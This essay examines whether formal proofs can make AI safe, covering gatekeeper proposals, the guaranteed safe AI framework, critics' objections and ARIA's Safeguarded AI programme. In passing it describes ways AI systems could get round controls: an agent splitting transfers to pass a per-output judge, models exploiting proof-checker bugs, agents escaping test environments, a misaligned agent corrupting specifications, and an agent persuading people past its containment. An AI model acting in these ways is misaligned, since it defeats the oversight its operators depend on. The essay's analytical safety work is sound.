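A judge of single outputs can also miss what an agent does over time. Suppose the judge rejects any bank transfer above £1,000. An agent that makes a hundred transfers of £900 moves £90,000, and the judge accepts every transfer. Melo and colleagues point out that a guarantee about one output does not extend to an agent that runs the model in a loop. Hatfield-Dodds thinks relying on AI that only gives advice would be unstable, because adding the loop is trivial and somebody will soon connect the advice to a robot.

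Melo and colleagues propose making the alignment of agents decidable by requiring that every AI eventually halts. But halting alone isn't enough. For any program p that receives no input, we can build an AI that, when given a number n, runs p for n steps, then gives an unacceptable reply if p has stopped by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This AI halts on every input, but it is aligned only if p never stops, so a method for deciding its alignment would solve the halting problem. Fixed limits on both the length of the input and the number of steps do make the question decidable, though in practice there would be far too many cases to try.

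### Guarding an AI instead of verifying it

MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose something like Melo's filter for the whole world. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that an AI's computations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions. Power stations, laboratories and computer networks could therefore block any action that comes without a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may take superhuman intelligence, but checking it is easy, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false mathematical statement. People would then not need to understand or trust the AI.

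This is the best answer to the argument from size, because nobody has to prove anything about the AI's weights. But it assumes that people can state what a safe action is and that the checker is sound. An AI that can't prove a falsehood may still find a bug that makes a checker accept one, as several models did with Lean in 2026.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human ability in every area. This is true but not very informative if only a proof counts as a guarantee. If high confidence is enough, the claim needs more support, since people have high confidence in many machines without any proof.

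*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the approach a general form with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that societies already hold critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that AI may soon be at least as critical. They also argue that above some level of risk, an AI's developers should have to supply the evidence that it is safe.

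In one version of the approach, the verifier examines a small gatekeeper between the AI and the world. Suppose an AI controls the water flowing into a tank 10 metres deep, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the level rises by at most half a metre a minute, and an emergency valve takes at most a minute to shut off the flow. The gatekeeper reads the level once a minute. If the level is 9 metres or less, the gatekeeper does not intervene. If the level is higher, the gatekeeper closes the valve.

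After a reading of 9 metres or less, the level is at most 9.5 metres at the next reading. If that reading is above 9, the valve starts to close, and the level can rise by at most another half metre, to 10 metres, before the flow stops. This proves that the tank never overflows, whatever the AI does.

The theorem depends on the world model, though. If a storm adds another 0.2 metres a minute, the level can rise from 9 metres to 9.7 and then 10.4. The proof also assumes that the gauge is accurate, the valve works and the AI can't tamper with either. The specification rules out only overflowing, so the AI could satisfy it and still drain the tank, leaving a town without water.

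Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and examining each one directly. He is right that the problem moves, but that can be progress if the new problem is easier. Measuring how fast a tank can fill is much easier than predicting what a huge neural network will do. The framework is therefore more promising for uses whose world model is as simple as the tank's than for uses that require modeling something like the whole internet.

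### Ordering DNA

The most contested example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Someone could use one to make a dangerous virus, so Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to come with proofs of safety. The work this would involve depends on exactly what must be proved.

One possible statement is that the machine never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers. DNA is a string made up of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. As a toy example, suppose the list contains only the sequence GATTACA. The machine's software checks every run of seven letters in an order against the list, which means 994 runs for an order of 1,000 letters. Proving that the software never misses a match is straightforward, because the specification is about strings of letters. Engineers would also have to show that the machine can't start until an order passes this check, which is harder but still ordinary verification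 of software and hardware.

The claim that the machine never makes anything harmful to people is much stronger. GATTACC isn't on the list, and facts about strings can't show whether it is harmful. A proof would require a definition of harm and a model of what the sequence would do in a human body. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict the effect of a new virus is to simulate it in the body over several years. The body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material found in people does.

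A cautious alternative between these two statements is that the machine makes only sequences that laboratories have long used safely. Proving this would be about as easy as for the list of dangers, and it would protect people much better. But the machine would refuse every new sequence, including those for new medicines. Similarly, the eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs because it can't prove they are safe.

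Advocates of formal verification wrote of machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is a claim about a list. Dickson's essay also quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as wanting proof that the "risk of harmful applications" stays below a conservative limit, which no list can establish. A reader who complained that the essay attacks a claim nobody had made was therefore mistaken in saying that the advocates wrote only of the first. The critics are right that the second, stronger claim is far out of reach, but the weaker one is feasible and would be worth having.

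Another reader doubted that anyone could usefully calculate the behaviour of a complex system far into the future. Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't need a simulation. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring without friction has constant energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² is at most E, so x is at most √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its rest position.

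Engineers use the same idea for more complicated machines. They look for a quantity that, like energy, can't pass a certain limit, and then prove that the machine is safe as long as the quantity stays within that limit. For some controllers, a neural network can learn to calculate such a quantity, and a separate program checks that it has the right properties. But the method requires finding a suitable quantity first, and nobody knows one that separates harmless DNA from harmful DNA, or honest replies from dishonest ones.

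### Bridges and Mars landers

Dickson's general objection is much like Fetzer's, that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a verification tool to check that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By one analysis that Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Similarly, the makers of self-driving cars verify properties of the models on board, but do not prove that a car will never crash.

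Omohundro answered with the example of bridges. About five million exist, and they rarely fall, because engineers have precise rules for safe designs and know when those rules apply. One could write the rules in Lean and have an AI prove that each new design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the AI.

Proving that a design follows engineering rules is a good idea, but the proof would not show that the rules work. People believe that bridges built by the rules stay up because of centuries of experience, many tests and some collapses. General AI agents do not yet have rules backed by such evidence. A company could prove that its agent follows a rulebook written this year, but nobody would know how well the rulebook works.

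Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the basic laws behind everything in daily life, so the rules that Dickson thinks are missing do exist. Even if that is right, the laws don't help much here, because no computer could use them to calculate what a virus does to a person or how a reader reacts to an article.

The two men also disagreed about whether AI would help. In 2024 Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by about 2026. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proofs, but he thought modelling and specification were the harder problems and didn't expect AI to help much with them in time. So far Omohundro looks right about proofs, and Dickson about modelling and specification. AI agents have since translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and verified xv6, while specifications remain the bottleneck even for ordinary code.

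Dickson also argues that even if a theorem is perfect, a customer has to know that the machine on the desk, or the chatbot online, is the one the theorem describes. He concludes that proofs about AI systems would need continuous physical inspection. That may be too pessimistic for chatbots, because FlashProve, which is designed to prove which model produced a reply, addresses part of the problem. But it is only a prototype, and knowing which model replied doesn't show that the model is safe.

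### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build gatekeepers for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials, and to use their success to help persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

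ARIA has since changed the plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to train AI models for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA also dropped the next round of trials with physical systems and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false.

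Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds a political reason in its revised thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*. She says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Without agreement, gatekeepers are much less useful, because they restrain only the AI systems whose owners install them. Omohundro had conceded a similar point when a reader of Dickson's essay suggested that a hostile AI could set up its own hidden infrastructure. He called the problem "potentially huge" and said that his long-term designs need every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

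None of these reasons involves a failed proof, so the change of plan is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work. But cybersecurity is a much easier place to start than clinical trials, because the surroundings are mostly software and a requirement such as "no program can read another program's memory" is already close to mathematics. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

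ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay, describes a plan to work in eight-week sprints so that teams can set more ambitious goals as AI improves. As of December 2026, ARIA presents these projects as tests, not finished results. The earlier work it highlights includes mathematical models of drug supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. That work does not include a gatekeeper in charge of a frontier AI.

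Ammann accepts much of what the critics say. She argues in her thesis that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to examine those carefully. She also lists as an open question how far the programme still depends on the AI models being reasonably well aligned. A gatekeeper was supposed to make that unnecessary, but if AI agents also help to write the specification and the world model, a badly aligned agent could compromise them.

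### How much of the argument survives

The best-supported conclusion is that proofs can't replace other evidence about AI. Proofs rely on assumptions that somebody has to check, such as how fast a tank fills or whether a processor matches its manual. The advocates' own comparisons support this conclusion. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that AGI should be illegal without quantitative limits on its risk, as new drugs are. The limits for drugs come from clinical trials, which test them on samples of patients. But proofs about bridges and sorting programs also need other evidence, so this need is no special reason to give up on proofs about AI.

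There is also good, though weaker, evidence that proofs can secure parts of the system around an AI. In 2026 AI agents got out of their test environments. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links security incidents of this kind to growing public concern. The escapes show that containment itself depends on ordinary software. Engineers already know how to state many of the properties such software needs, for example that a program can affect nothing outside its own memory except through one approved channel. The proofs about seL4 and xv6 suggest that AI-written proofs could cover a good part of this software.

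It is uncertain whether anyone can verify containment for a complete data centre, including its graphics processors, network equipment and staff. Even a verified container would not settle which messages should be allowed through the approved channel. An agent that can send messages can persuade a person to do what it cannot do itself, and a theorem about memory does not rule that out.

Proofs about an AI's own conduct are different because, for most of what people want, nobody has yet stated what to prove. Tegmark's talk describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. Software extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. If this worked for larger networks, their size would be much less of an obstacle. But it worked here partly because everyone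 agrees on what addition is. Even if researchers had the same kind of program for an AI's answers to questions about medicine or politics, and a machine that could prove any true theorem about it, they would still have to decide which theorem to prove.

Developers may be able to specify an agent's conduct piece by piece. For example, "never transfer more than £1,000 a day" is already a precise rule. The sceptics' argument gives no reason to think that useful rules of this kind will run out soon, but it is a reason to doubt that a collection of them will amount to "behaves well", since the agent may find harmful actions that none of the rules forbids.
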